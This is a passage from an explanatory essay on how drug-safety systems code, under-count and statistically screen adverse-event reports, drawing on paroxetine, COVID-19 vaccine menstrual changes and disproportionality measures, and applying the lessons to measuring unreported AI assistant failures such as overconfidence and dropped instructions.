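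The paroxetine records also show the opposite fault, in which staff spread one problem over many terms. By the end of 2002, the regulator had received 8,625 Yellow Cards about the drug and recorded 19,017 reactions under 1,067 terms. One card described a woman who had taken an overdose and experienced hallucinations, sweating, shaking, slurred speech, nausea and a foul taste. Staff recorded it under eleven terms, among them "Taste altered" and "Eyelid retraction". Each symptom went into a separate total, so the totals did not show that one person had experienced them together.

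Reports of intentional overdoses were split across categories in a more serious way. The regulator classified 35 reports as "Non-accidental overdose" and another 32 as "Overdose NOS" (not otherwise specified), both outside the group for suicidal behaviour. Many of the texts suggested suicidal intent, but a reader who looked only under the suicide heading would have missed these reports.

The regulator told Medawar and Herxheimer that its staff kept strictly to the terms on the Yellow Card unless the reporter had made an obvious mistake. This rule split reports of essentially the same thing into 1,370 "withdrawal reactions" and 18 cases of "dependence", because 18 reporters had happened to write "dependence" or "addiction". The rule also let the manufacturers' vocabulary into the data. Companies preferred to call withdrawal "discontinuation", and the share of Yellow Cards using that word rose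 from about 1% before 1997 to about 12% afterwards. Keeping the reporter's words is worthwhile, but if they also decide the category, a change in wording can look like a change in the drug's effects.

### Menstrual changes after COVID-19 vaccination

In early 2021, many people who had been vaccinated against COVID-19 began to describe unusually heavy, late or unexpected periods. In *Investigating trends in those who experience menstrual bleeding changes after SARS-CoV-2 vaccination*, Lee, Junkins and colleagues (2022) write that doctors and public health experts told the media there was "no data" to support a connection. Nobody had collected any, because vaccine trials typically monitor side effects closely for only seven days and the later follow-up did not include questions about menstruation. Lee and colleagues add that the dismissals helped people spreading false claims about infertility.

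The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, was meanwhile running a large survey called v-safe. People who signed up after a vaccination received text messages with links to short questionnaires, daily for the first week, weekly until the sixth, and again after three, six and twelve months. The CDC's *V-safe active surveillance for COVID-19 vaccine safety* (2022) gives the exact wording. In the first week, people could tick ten general symptoms:

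- chills, headache, joint pain, muscle or body aches, and tiredness
- nausea, vomiting, diarrhoea, abdominal pain, and a rash away from the injection site

The list had nothing about menstruation, although the questionnaire asked about pregnancy. A box under the list was for "Any other symptoms or health conditions you want to report". The questionnaire asked people who ticked "headache" to rate it as mild, moderate or severe, but it didn't ask for a rating when someone typed "very heavy period". From the second week on, the CDC dropped the list and asked people to describe any new or worsening symptoms. That suited menstrual changes better, since many people would not have had a period in the first seven days.

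People wrote many comments in the text boxes. In *Menstrual irregularities and vaginal bleeding after COVID-19 vaccination*, Wong, Heilig and colleagues (2022) used a natural language inference model to search the comments from December 2020 to January 2022. This type of language model takes a comment and a statement, such as "the writer's period has changed", and judges whether the comment implies the statement. It can sort comments into a new category without first training on thousands of hand-labelled examples.

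Wong and colleagues found that 62,679 women mentioned menstruation or vaginal bleeding, about 1.0% of the nearly six million women in v-safe. Of the relevant comments, 83.6% concerned the timing of periods and 67.0% their severity, and many mentioned both. Another 4.0% described bleeding around or after the menopause, and the women who wrote these were more likely to seek medical care.

Wong and colleagues looked for menstrual comments because people had already been reporting such changes elsewhere, so the model did not discover the problem. The free text preserved the evidence until someone looked for it. If v-safe had offered only the ten boxes and "none", no model could have recovered those 62,679 accounts.

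The 1.0% is also a poor guide to how often periods changed. *Menstruation and covid-19 vaccination*, by the immunologist Victoria Male (2022), describes a Norwegian study in which researchers asked 5,688 people about specific menstrual changes, such as unexpected bleeding or unusually bad pain. Of these, 37.8% reported at least one even in cycles before vaccination. The two studies covered different people and times, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but most of the gap probably arises because the Norwegian researchers asked about specific changes. Many people who wouldn't volunteer a change they regard as normal will confirm it when asked.

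Other reporting systems received similar accounts. According to Gibson, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Covid-19 vaccination and menstrual cycle length in the Apple Women’s Health Study*, VAERS, the US system for spontaneous vaccine reports, did not actively collect information about menstrual cycles, yet more than 11,000 people had reported a menstrual problem to it by April 2022. Britain's Yellow Card scheme received over 50,000 such reports.

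These totals could not show whether the vaccines were responsible, because periods vary naturally and, as Male points out, the British regulator had no comparison data from unvaccinated people. But the signal in VAERS did lead the US National Institutes of Health to set aside $1.67 million for research. Male describes the first result, a study of 3,959 users of a period-tracking app. Gibson and colleagues later did a larger study. *Covid-19 vaccination and menstrual bleeding disturbances among women of fertile age* (Magnus, Caspersen and colleagues, 2024) used Norwegian health records instead, so it counted only problems that a general practitioner had diagnosed.

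| Study | People | What the researchers measured | Change after vaccination |
|---|---|---|---|
| App users, described by Male | 3,959 | Length of cycle | None after the first dose; 0.45 days longer after the second |
| Gibson and colleagues | 9,652 | Length of cycle | 0.50 days longer with the first mRNA dose, 0.39 with the second |
| Norwegian cohort, described by Male | 5,688 | Heavier bleeding, by the participants' own account | About 1.9 times as likely after the first dose |
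| Magnus and colleagues | 666,467 | New diagnoses of menstrual disturbance | 29% higher rate; 3% when never-vaccinated women are left out |

The average effect on the menstrual cycle was small, and in the studies that tracked cycle length, it soon returned to normal. In the study in the last row, Magnus and colleagues first found more diagnoses among vaccinated women. But women who never got vaccinated may differ from the rest in other ways, including some the records don't show. When the team left them out and compared the remaining women before and after vaccination, the difference fell to 3%, which was well within chance. A Swedish study of 2.9 million women, which Magnus and colleagues summarise, also didn't support a causal link between vaccination and menstrual disorders.

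The diaries and the diagnoses are consistent, because hardly anyone sees a doctor about a period that is half a day late. An increase in heavy bleeding is less certain, because the studies that found one mostly relied on people's memories. The European Medicines Agency still recommended in October 2022 that heavy bleeding be listed as a possible side effect of the mRNA vaccines.

The small averages hid larger changes for some people. App users who received both doses within a single cycle had their next period 2.32 days late on average. Gibson and colleagues found that a second mRNA dose lengthened the cycle by 1.43 days when given in the first part of the cycle and shortened it by 0.97 days when given in the last two weeks. Pooled, these opposite effects came to 0.39 days.

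The least common complaints may have been the most medically important. Bleeding after menopause always needs investigation because it can be a sign of cancer. *Unexpected vaginal bleeding and COVID-19 vaccination in nonmenstruating women* (2023) followed 7,725 postmenopausal women in Norway for eight to nine months, and 3.3% had unexpected bleeding. The risk was two to three times as high in the four weeks after vaccination as before it. A single category called "menstrual problem" would have mixed these women with the far larger number of women whose periods were slightly late.

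### Narrow terms scatter cases, broad terms bury them

Paroxetine's electric shocks vanished into a term that was too broad, and its overdoses were spread over terms that were too narrow. Some simple arithmetic shows what each does to an analyst's chance of noticing a new harm. Suppose a harm adds *e* reports a year to a term that normally receives *b*. If the reports arrive independently, the normal count will vary from year to year by roughly the square root of *b*. The harm stands out to the extent that it exceeds this variation:

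$$\text{visibility} = \frac{e}{\sqrt{b}}$$

If coders spread both the normal and the extra reports evenly over *k* narrow terms, the visibility in each becomes

$$\frac{e/k}{\sqrt{b/k}} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{k}} \cdot \frac{e}{\sqrt{b}}$$

Here is an invented harm that adds 20 reports a year:

| How staff code the reports | Normal reports per term | Extra reports per term | Normal variation | Visibility |
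|---|---|---|---|---|
| One term that fits the harm | 25 | 20 | 5 | 4 |
| Four narrow terms, evenly split | 6.25 | 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| One broad term | 400 | 20 | 20 | 1 |

The reports are the same in every row. In the second row, each term has gone up enough that an analyst might look twice. In the third, the increase is no larger than an ordinary fluctuation.

Narrow terms sometimes do better, however. If all 20 extra reports fall under one of the four narrow terms, the visibility there is 20 divided by 2.5, or 8, twice that under the term covering all four. This happened with the electric shocks, a specific complaint with its own term. A harm that people describe in different ways, such as suicidal behaviour, benefits from a wider term. WHO-ART, an older dictionary from the World Health Organization's drug monitoring programme, had far fewer terms than MedDRA. On this reasoning, moving from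 WHO-ART to MedDRA should make specific harms easier to see and those described in varied ways harder to see, unless analysts regroup the terms.

MedDRA has ready-made groups for that purpose, called Standardised MedDRA Queries. Each lists preferred terms related to one medical condition, wherever they sit in the hierarchy. Version 25.1 has 110 of them, according to LIMSWiki. Many have a narrow form, which gathers the cases most likely to be relevant, and a broad form, which catches more cases but also more false matches. In the invented example, a query that gathered exactly the four narrow terms would restore the visibility to 4. A broader query that also brought in 75 unrelated reports a year would reduce it to 2, no better than looking at one of the narrow terms alone.

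The groups also matter when regulators report their findings to doctors. CIOMS (2025), an international council of medical science organisations, notes that version 24.1 of MedDRA had over 25,000 preferred terms. This allows precise coding, but a drug label that lists many near-synonyms separately can make the overall risk hard to see. CIOMS's *MLG Concept Paper* (2018) discusses when MedDRA's own higher levels are good enough for grouping such terms. They may be for kidney stones, because the high level term "Renal lithiasis" covers just three closely related preferred terms. In other cases, the hierarchy can't describe related conditions "selectively and completely". A group can then hide a risk by leaving some cases scattered under other terms or by mixing them with unrelated ones.

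The best way to group reports depends on the question. *Pharmacovigilance analysis of the Vigibase on antidepressants-related withdrawal syndrome* counted 31,688 reports of withdrawal in the World Health Organization's database and found an unusually large share of them for 23 antidepressants. One broad heading works well for finding out which drugs cause withdrawal, but a patient could not have learned from it that the jolts in her head were a withdrawal symptom.

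A ready-made query is of little use for a harm that nobody has yet recognised, because someone must first realise which complaints to group together. It is also easier to combine narrow codes than to divide a broad one. The Medicines Control Agency could produce its count of electric shocks within weeks because it had kept the specific term underneath "Paraesthesia". Suicidal behaviour after a dose increase had no code at any level, so someone had to read the text of the reports to find those cases.

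Medawar and colleagues proposed that regulators have one or two people read all the reports about a group of drugs together, instead of one at a time as they arrived. They said that reading hundreds of emails in one go had shown them patterns they would otherwise have missed. Nobody had tested this, and a reader who expects a pattern may find one that isn't there. But the reading would not have taken long. At 40 words each, all 1,370 withdrawal reports on paroxetine from twelve years would come to about 55,000 words, the length of a short novel.

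## How many harms go unreported, and which ones?

The 1,370 Yellow Cards on paroxetine withdrawal covered only patients whose doctors had filled in a card. Nobody knows how many other patients had the same symptoms, because spontaneous reporting records only the harms that someone reports. To estimate that number, researchers need a second count that doesn't depend on anyone deciding to report.

### How researchers measure under-reporting

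The second count comes from active monitoring. Researchers phone everyone in a group of patients, for example, or read through hospital records, and then check how many of the harms they found had also reached the reporting system. If they find *A* harms and people had reported *r* of them, then

$$\text{under-reporting rate} = 1 - \frac{r}{A}$$

Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) and found a median under-reporting rate of 94%, equivalent to 12 reports for every 200 harms. In the middle half of the results, the rate ranged from 82% to 98%, so people reported between two and 18 of every 100 harms.

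Most serious drug reactions also went unreported. In five general practice studies, the median under-reporting rate was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, the rate for serious reactions was still 95%.

Toxic epidermal necrolysis, a drug reaction in which large areas of skin come away, is life-threatening and hard to overlook. Yet Canada's reporting programme received only 25 reports of it between 1995 and 2000. Mittmann, Knowles and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the Extent of Under-Reporting of Serious Adverse Drug Reactions*, compared this with two other counts. Burn centres told them of 250 cases, which would mean 10% were reported. National hospital records put the share at only 4%, but that figure depends on an estimate because the records used one code for this disease and other skin conditions. The researchers estimated that 15.5% of the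 4,349 admissions under that code, or 674, were toxic epidermal necrolysis.

The share reported also varies greatly from one reaction to another. Barrow, Waller and Wise (2006), in *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders*, compared Yellow Cards with British hospital records for 20 types of reaction. The number of cards ranged from 0% to 130% of the number of hospital episodes. A true reporting rate can't exceed 100%, so for at least one type the two sources weren't counting the same cases. Even so, an average rate would be a poor guide to any particular reaction.

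*Underreporting and Triggering Factors for Reporting ADRs of Two Ophthalmic Drugs* (Contreras-Salinas, Baiza-Durán and colleagues, 2022) compares the reactions to glaucoma eye drops that patients described by phone with those reported spontaneously to the manufacturer, which employed all the researchers. Callers phoned 246 patients in Peru three times over 60 days and heard about 94 reactions. Over five and a half years, the company had received 75 spontaneous reports from 13 countries, where it had sold about 195 million daily doses. Per dose, the rate of spontaneous reports was 0.006% of the rate in the phone study. The paper calls this figure the "underreporting ratio", but it is the share of reactions that people did report, so the under-reporting rate would be 99.994%. This estimate is very rough because the countries differ and people didn't use every dose they bought.

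Eye irritation, a mild and expected effect, made up 76 of the 94 reactions in the phone study but only 19 of the 75 spontaneous reports. Blurred vision came up five times by phone and six times in the spontaneous reports. These numbers are small, but they suggest that blurred vision was about five times as likely as irritation to lead to a report.

Newer national figures come from US hospitals, where staff are supposed to record harm to patients. *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, a 2012 report by the inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG), estimated that these systems captured 14% of harm events among patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme mainly for older people. HHS OIG's 2025 follow-up, *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, traced events from October 2018 and found that hospitals had captured about half.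 Some of the apparent improvement may come from the method, since the later study also counted events that hospitals had detected through other kinds of surveillance.

### Why people don't report

In 1976 the British doctor William Inman listed attitudes, later known as the "seven deadly sins", that keep doctors from reporting side effects. *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) reviews 65 later studies for these attitudes. Ignorance appeared in 86.2% of the studies, lethargy in 84.6% and complacency, the belief that only well-tolerated drugs reach the market, in 46.2%. In the studies that mentioned each attitude, an average of 37.8% of respondents gave ignorance as a reason for not reporting, and 33.3% gave lethargy.

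There is much less research on patients. *Factors associated with underreporting of adverse drug reactions by patients* (Costa, Abeijon and colleagues, 2023) found 13 studies. Ignorance was again the most common reason for not reporting, given by 10.8% to 72.6% of respondents. Only 3.7% to 17.1% gave lethargy as a reason, which suggests that telling patients they can report would help more than shortening the form.

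Sorting the reasons by the steps from event to action shows that the labels cover quite different problems:

| Step | Health professionals | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing the harm | Don't recognise the reaction | Don't recognise the reaction |
| Blaming the product | Trust that drugs on the market are safe; think the cause is nearly impossible to establish | Trust that drugs on the market are safe |
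| Reporting it | Don't know what to report or where; fear looking foolish; fear a lawsuit; think one case adds nothing; lack time or a form | Don't know they can report; leave it to the doctor; find it too much work; have already recovered; heard nothing after an earlier report |

"Ignorance" belongs in both the first and third rows because it covers doctors who don't recognise the reaction and need medical training, as well as doctors who don't know where to send the form and need an address. The surveys also probably understate the first row, because people who never noticed a harm can't tell a researcher why they didn't report it.

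Doctors also choose which reactions to report. Aung, Walker and colleagues (2022), in *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*, list the reasons physicians gave for not reporting: the reaction was already well known (75.6%), it was too trivial (71.1%), or its cause was uncertain (66.3%). Physicians were most likely to report a serious, unknown reaction to a new drug. Reporting this way makes sense for discovering new side effects, but it works badly for measuring how often a known one happens, which is what we need to know about overconfidence. All three reasons would also apply to the student's dropped instruction, since people already know that chatbots forget things, one extra citation seems trivial, and she may think she caused the problem herself.

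US hospital staff gave similar explanations. According to *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events* in Becker's Hospital Review, staff didn't regard 46% of the missed events as harm, mostly because they were known complications or side effects. Another 20% were hard to distinguish from the patient's illness, and 16% didn't meet the hospital's own criteria, which in several hospitals covered only serious injury or death. The inspector general recommended a common taxonomy of harm.

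Reports can also disappear after people file them. Buabeng, Dsane-Aidoo and colleagues (2023), in *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions*, found that about 97% of suspected reactions in a Ghanaian municipality over five years never reached the national centre. Of the 1,192 missing reports, 1,188 had reached the municipal health office, which didn't pass them on. These reports came from public health programmes such as school deworming, and encouraging the people who filed them would not have helped. In the US study, hospitals had to report 15 of the events they had captured to outside authorities but reported only five, according to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*.

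### Publicity, new drugs and new rules

The number of reports can rise or fall while the number of harms stays the same, for example because of publicity. Graeff, Wehler and colleagues (2025) found in *Comparative Analysis of Drugs Frequently Suspected of Causing Adverse Drug Reactions* that when the media discussed the possible psychiatric effects of hormonal contraceptives, the share of reports that came from patients rose from 23.5% to 98.6%. Reports of anxiety and depression rose from 10.6% to 38.8%, and reports of sexual dysfunction from 6.9% to 47.3%. Some of those women may have had the symptoms for years and only now connected them with the drug, while others may have blamed the drug for symptoms it hadn't caused. The counts alone don't show how many women were in each group.

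New products attract attention too. Graeff and colleagues compared 2,022 German reports from 2017 with 2,215 patients who had come to four emergency departments because of a drug reaction. Cholesterol-lowering drugs, which included a new class, were the most frequently suspected drugs in the reports but weren't among the top five in the emergency departments. Some of this difference is expected because emergency departments see mainly urgent reactions. Patients aged 80 or over made up 27.3% of the emergency cases but only 10.8% of the reports.

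In 1984 J.C.P. Weber proposed that reports of harm from a drug peak two years after it goes on sale. Researchers disagree about whether this "Weber effect" is a general pattern. Regulators watch new drugs closely and ask doctors to report on them, and the number of patients taking a new drug also changes quickly. Either could produce the peak even if doctors don't lose interest afterwards.

Reporting rates sometimes change for administrative reasons. In *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*, Dubrall, Domgörgen and colleagues (2026) divided the number of reports by the number of patients with prescriptions. The rate more than doubled, from 5.6 reports per 10,000 patients in 2017 to 12.3 in 2018, but the rate for serious reactions hardly moved. Since November 2017, EU rules had required drug companies to forward non-serious reports to the European database, and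 most of the increase consisted of such reports from patients. Someone who saw only the total might have wrongly concluded that German medicines had become twice as dangerous.

Dubrall and colleagues add that most estimates of under-reporting are probably out of date, because the rules and the people reporting have changed. The 94% figure is probably out of date too. It is still good evidence that doctors reported few of the harms they saw, but it is not a sound basis for estimating the number of harms from today's reports, least of all for AI.

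### Why uneven reporting does more damage than low reporting

Suppose an obvious fault and a subtle fault in an AI assistant each occur 10,000 times in a month. Users report the obvious one 5% of the time and the subtle one 0.05% of the time. The company would receive 500 reports of the obvious fault and five of the subtle one, and would reasonably conclude that the obvious fault is a hundred times as common.

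If users reported both faults only 0.05% of the time, the company would receive about five reports of each. It would know less overall, but it wouldn't be misled about which fault was more common. In general, if fault 1 occurs *N*₁ times and users report a share *q*₁ of those failures, and likewise for fault 2, the ratio of the reports is

$$\frac{R_1}{R_2} = \frac{N_1}{N_2} \times \frac{q_1}{q_2}$$

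If users report the same share of both kinds of failure, the reports show the correct ratio between them, however low that share is. If the shares differ, the ratio is wrong, and collecting more reports doesn't correct it. A campaign that doubled both shares would produce 1,000 reports of the first kind and ten of the second, which is still 100 to 1. Correcting for average under-reporting doesn't change the ratio either. If the company assumed that users report 6% of all failures, it would estimate 8,333 failures of the first kind and 83 of the second.

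Changes over time can mislead the company even more. Say that in the next month it makes the obvious fault slightly rarer, and the same update doubles the subtle one:

| Fault | Failures, month 1 | Reports, month 1 | Failures, month 2 | Reports, month 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious (5% reported) | 10,000 | 500 | 9,000 | 450 |
| Subtle (0.05% reported) | 10,000 | 5 | 20,000 | 10 |
| Both | 20,000 | 505 | 29,000 | 460 |

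The update looks like a success because complaints have fallen by 9%, even though failures have risen by 45%. An analyst who tracked the subtle fault separately would see reports of it rise from five to ten, but a count that averages five will reach ten or more by chance about 3% of the time.

The hundredfold difference in this example is invented, but some reporting rates in medicine differ by more. By the lower estimate, Canadians reported 4% of cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, whereas the figures for the glaucoma drops imply that people reported about 0.002% of cases of eye irritation.

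### What AI users report

The closest research on AI looks at complaints that users type into the conversation. In *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to label 100,000 English conversations with ChatGPT from 2023 and 2024. The users had agreed to publication in return for free access. Claude judged that 62,557 conversations had failed in some way. In 79% of these, the user gave no open sign that anything was wrong.

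That figure overstates how often users let a failure pass, because in 63% of the sampled conversations the user wrote only one message and had no later one in which to complain. In longer conversations, 50% of failures drew no visible complaint, which is a fairer estimate. Potts and Sudhof also had four newer models answer 2,000 of the old single-message prompts. The failure rate fell from 41.7% to under 10%, and most of the remaining failures were still "invisible". But no user saw the new answers, so the test doesn't measure whether people now complain more or less.

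Complaints were most common in software development, where users are often experts and can easily notice when a program doesn't run. This unevenness, also seen in medicine, would lead a company that relied on complaints to hear too much about code and too little about subjects such as history.

Two of the study's categories resemble overconfidence and dropped instructions. In "the confidence trap", the assistant gives a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it, as the traveller did. Counting these cases doesn't measure calibration, because nobody counted the equally confident answers that were right. In "the drift", the conversation gradually moves away from the user's goal. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) defines this category to include both lost user requirements and answers that wander off topic. The student's eleventh answer was entirely on topic, so a search for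 drift could easily miss it.

Other figures suggest that feedback is rarer still. *Feedback by Design* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 1.02 million ChatGPT conversations in which about 3.9% contained any feedback, often as vague as "wrong". About 13% of the conversations that Potts and Sudhof studied had a failure with at least some visible sign of trouble. The two projects defined their terms differently. Both looked at what users typed, so neither measures the share of failures that users report to a company.

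To find out why feedback is so poor, Sharma and colleagues interviewed 16 people, 11 of whom regularly used AI for complex tasks. They identified four barriers:

- The assistant keeps losing the goal of the conversation, and the user gives up on it.
- Checking an answer takes effort, so people who are short of time skip it.
- Users can tell that something is off but can't put it into words.
- Users write too little for anyone to act on.

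Ten of the 16 users named loss of context, more than named any other problem. They noticed the assistant forgetting what they wanted and blamed it, but then they retyped the request, started a new conversation, tried a competitor's product or finished the work themselves. "Most of the time, out of sheer laziness, I just reprompt it," one said. Several of the less experienced users didn't know they could give feedback at all.

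This suggests that reports of the two failures are mostly lost at different steps. Experienced users notice many dropped instructions, but they can fix them quickly and have no reason to tell the company. Reports of overconfidence tend to be lost earlier, because a user who doesn't check the answer sees nothing to complain about. Sixteen interviews can't establish this, especially as most of the experienced users came from technology companies and universities. They probably notice more than other people do; the student, for example, noticed nothing.

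App-store reviews also show what users complain about. *My AI is Lying to Me*, a 2025 study of such reviews, uses "hallucination" for output that is false, makes no sense, contradicts its source or departs from what the user wanted. The traveller's date and the student's citation could both count as hallucinations under that definition. The share of reviews that mention false answers also can't be turned into a reporting rate, because a review doesn't show how many answers the reviewer received or how many were false.

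### How to measure the missing rates

No published study gives an under-reporting rate for overconfidence or dropped instructions. A company could measure the rate for dropped instructions much as the eye-drop study did, but with the same users in both counts.

The company would take a random sample of conversations in which the user gave a lasting instruction, and have people check every later answer against that instruction. Suppose there were 10 million such conversations in a month, and checkers found a dropped instruction in 100 of 2,000 sampled. That would imply about 500,000 conversations with the failure, give or take a fifth. The company would then read all the reports from the same month, including comments and emails, and count the ones that described a dropped instruction, whatever category the user had chosen. If there were 250, users would have reported 0.05% of the failures,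 an under-reporting rate of 99.95%.

The company could ask the 100 users in the sample a neutral question soon afterwards, such as whether the assistant had kept to their instructions. Checking whether they had sent reports wouldn't be enough, because at a reporting rate of 0.05%, the most likely number of reports from them is zero. Their answers would show how many had noticed the dropped instructions, and a follow-up question could establish whom they blamed and whether they had thought of reporting it. The company would need to put the same questions to users whose instructions the assistant had followed, because some of them would also say that it hadn't.

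Overconfidence is harder to measure because nobody can tell which of a model's confident errors a well-calibrated model would have avoided. The company could still check a sample of answers and compare how often users report confident errors and hedged ones. It could also repeat the check on several versions of its model to see whether the more overconfident versions attract more reports per million answers. If they don't, a fall in complaints would not be evidence that calibration had improved.

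## How do drug-safety agencies find a signal in incomplete reports?

Drug-safety agencies can't ask every patient about every possible harm, so they look for patterns in the reports they receive. The European Medicines Agency collected nearly 1.8 million reports in 2025 and screens them by computer for disproportionality, which means that one kind of event makes up an unusually large share of the reports about one product. The method compares reports only with other reports, so the agency can use it without knowing how many people took the drug.

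### The two-by-two table

A hypothetical AI company lets users report that the assistant "ignored my instruction". The company has just released a new version of its model, and older versions are still in use.

| | Ignored an instruction | Any other complaint | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | *a* = 40 | *b* = 960 | 1,000 |
| Older versions | *c* = 200 | *d* = 19,800 | 20,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides the complaint's share of the reports about the new version by its share of the reports about the others:

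$$\text{PRR} = \frac{a/(a+b)}{c/(c+d)} = \frac{4\%}{1\%} = 4$$

At the older versions' rate, 10 of the new version's 1,000 reports would have concerned ignored instructions. There were 40.

The reporting odds ratio (ROR) uses odds instead of shares:

$$\text{ROR} = \frac{a/b}{c/d} = \frac{40/960}{200/19{,}800} \approx 4.1$$

The two ratios are close whenever the complaint is a small part of all reports. Either can be high by chance when there are few reports, so analysts also calculate a 95% confidence interval. For the ROR it is

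$$\exp\left(\ln \text{ROR} \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{1}{a}+\frac{1}{b}+\frac{1}{c}+\frac{1}{d}}\right)$$

which gives 2.9 to 5.8 here. The smallest number in the table causes most of the uncertainty. In this example, 1/40 makes up 80% of the sum under the root, so collecting more reports about the older versions would hardly narrow the interval.

Cutroneo, Sartori and colleagues (2024), in *Conducting and interpreting disproportionality analyses derived from spontaneous reporting systems*, list the usual thresholds:

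| Measure | Usual threshold |
|---|---|
| PRR | At least 2, with at least 3 reports and a chi-square (a test of whether chance could explain the difference) of at least 4 |
| PRR or ROR | Lower end of the 95% interval above 1, with at least 3 or 5 reports |
| Information component | Lower end of the 95% interval above 0 |
| EBGM | Lower end of the 90% interval at least 2 |

The new version easily passes both the PRR and ROR rules. According to the European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on good pharmacovigilance practices (GVP) Module IX Addendum I* (2017), the choice of threshold affects performance much more than the choice of measure. Staff get too many false alarms if the threshold is too low, and find real harms late or never if it is too high. The guideline recommends reducing false alarms by requiring more reports rather than a higher ratio, because a higher ratio would exclude harms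 that a drug makes only moderately more common.

### Small counts

The last two measures in the table are Bayesian. They start from the assumption that a product has no unusual problem and move away from it as reports accumulate, which prevents a handful of reports from producing a huge ratio. Analysts call this shrinkage. The information component (IC) compares the observed number of reports, *O*, with the number expected if product and complaint were unrelated, *E*. The common form adds half a report to each:

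$$\text{IC} = \log_2 \frac{O + 0.5}{E + 0.5}$$

If three reports arrive where 0.1 were expected, the plain ratio is 30, and shrinkage reduces it to 5.8. If 300 reports arrive where 10 were expected, the plain ratio is also 30, but shrinkage reduces it only to 28.6. The EBGM (empirical Bayes geometric mean) also shrinks ratios, but by an amount that depends on how the ratios vary across the whole database.

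In a 2026 analysis of US reports on paroxetine by Chokkakula, Guo and Zhang, withdrawal syndrome had 6,601 reports and a reporting odds ratio (ROR) of 27, while "carcinogenic effect on offspring" had three reports and an ROR of 952. The paper also gives those three reports an empirical Bayes geometric mean (EBGM) of 239. That is exactly the plain ratio of observed to expected reports, so the calculation seems to have left out the shrinkage, which lowers high ratios based on few reports. Adding half a report to both the observed and expected counts would reduce the ratio to about 7.

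### Why the method needs no denominator

*Challenges in Assessing COVID-19 Vaccines Safety Signals* (2023) explains that researchers developed disproportionality analysis because the number of people using a product is usually unknown. Some algebra shows how it gets round this. Let version 1 have *U*₁ users, who each experience *r*₁ ignored instructions and *s*₁ other faults on average. Let the share of faults that users report depend on the version (*g*₁) and on the kind of fault (*h* for ignored instructions, *k* for the rest). With the same notation for version 2,

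$$\text{ROR} = \frac{U_1 r_1 g_1 h \,/\, U_1 s_1 g_1 k}{U_2 r_2 g_2 h \,/\, U_2 s_2 g_2 k} = \frac{r_1/s_1}{r_2/s_2}$$

The numbers of users and the reporting shares all cancel out of the ratio. If the new version's users are twice as likely to report any fault, perhaps because the button is larger, the ratio doesn't change. It also doesn't change if people report ignored instructions far less often than insults, as long as this is equally true for every version. Uneven reporting makes it misleading to compare two faults with each other, but disproportionality analysis compares the same fault across products.

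Other distortions do not cancel out. *Charting and Sidestepping the Pitfalls of Disproportionality Analysis* (Fusaroli, Sartori and colleagues, 2025) illustrates them with examples from the World Health Organization's database.

The most obvious source of distortion is publicity linking one product to one harm. Up to 1998, the database held one report of autism after the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine. In 1999 there were 42, compared with an expected 0.4, because a fraudulent paper, since retracted, had claimed a link. Similarly, a popular post claiming that a new version of an AI system ignores instructions would increase reports of that fault for that version alone.

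Different products also have different users. Reports about insulin included 167 strokes when 114 were expected, but people who take insulin have diabetes, which causes strokes. Among reports that mentioned diabetes, there were only 81 strokes when 166 were expected. Similarly, if programmers adopt a new model version first, and programmers give more instructions, that version will receive more complaints about ignored instructions even if it follows them just as well. Comparing programmers only with other programmers would correct for this, if the company knew which users were programmers.

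Some reports aren't independent. The cancer drug docetaxel had 886 reports of anhedonia, the inability to feel pleasure, where 101 were expected. Of these, 95% also listed the same six other complaints, including hair loss and emotional distress. Fusaroli and colleagues think these reports came from a single court case. Without them, there were fewer reports of anhedonia than expected.

For AI, the term *s* in the formula may cause the most trouble, because an update usually changes many things at once. If the new version ignores instructions exactly as often as before but has half as many other faults, the ROR is 2, and a good update appears to have made instruction-following worse.

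### Masking

Now suppose that the new version goes down for a day, and 3,000 people report that they can't log in. The 40 reports of ignored instructions are now 40 out of 4,000:

$$\text{PRR} = \frac{40/4{,}000}{200/20{,}000} = \frac{1\%}{1\%} = 1$$

The assistant ignores instructions as often as it did the day before, and the same 40 people have complained, but the signal is gone, an effect called masking. If the outage had affected the older versions instead, the ratio would have risen to 4.6.

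Drug companies in the Netherlands must forward any event that they can't rule out as a side effect, and their patient support programmes bring them many such events. *When More Is Less* (2018), by Klein, Scholl and colleagues, found that 89% of the 3,112 reports about an anaemia drug contained no sign that the drug had caused the event. The most common event was death, often in people who were already terminally ill. When the researchers removed the uninformative reports, 16 new statistical signals appeared, ten of which they thought worth evaluating. Another 27 signals disappeared because the uninformative reports had created them.

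Reports about another product can also mask a signal. Statins, which lower cholesterol, are known to cause rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, and account for 43% of the reports of it in the WHO database. This raises the number of reports that analysts expect for every other drug. In 2003 the antidepressant venlafaxine had 15 reports of rhabdomyolysis where 23 were expected, which looked reassuring. After removing the reports that involved statins, Fusaroli and colleagues found 14 where six were expected. With the statin reports left in, the signal didn't appear until 2010. Similarly, if an old model version drew many reports of ignored instructions, those reports could hide the same fault in a new version.

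It is less clear how often masking matters. In *Assessing the extent and impact of the masking effect*, Maignen, Hauben and colleagues (2014) found some masking in about 60% of the drug-event pairs they examined in the EU's database, but important masking in only 0.003%. Masking can still be severe for particular events. A 2026 study of US reports, *Glucocorticoid-centered drug spectrum of non-jaw osteonecrosis*, used as negative controls 34 drugs that shouldn't cause this bone disease. Their ROR should have been around 1, but the median was 0.16 because a few other drugs dominated the reports. Removing the three main groups of those drugs raised the median only to 0.44.

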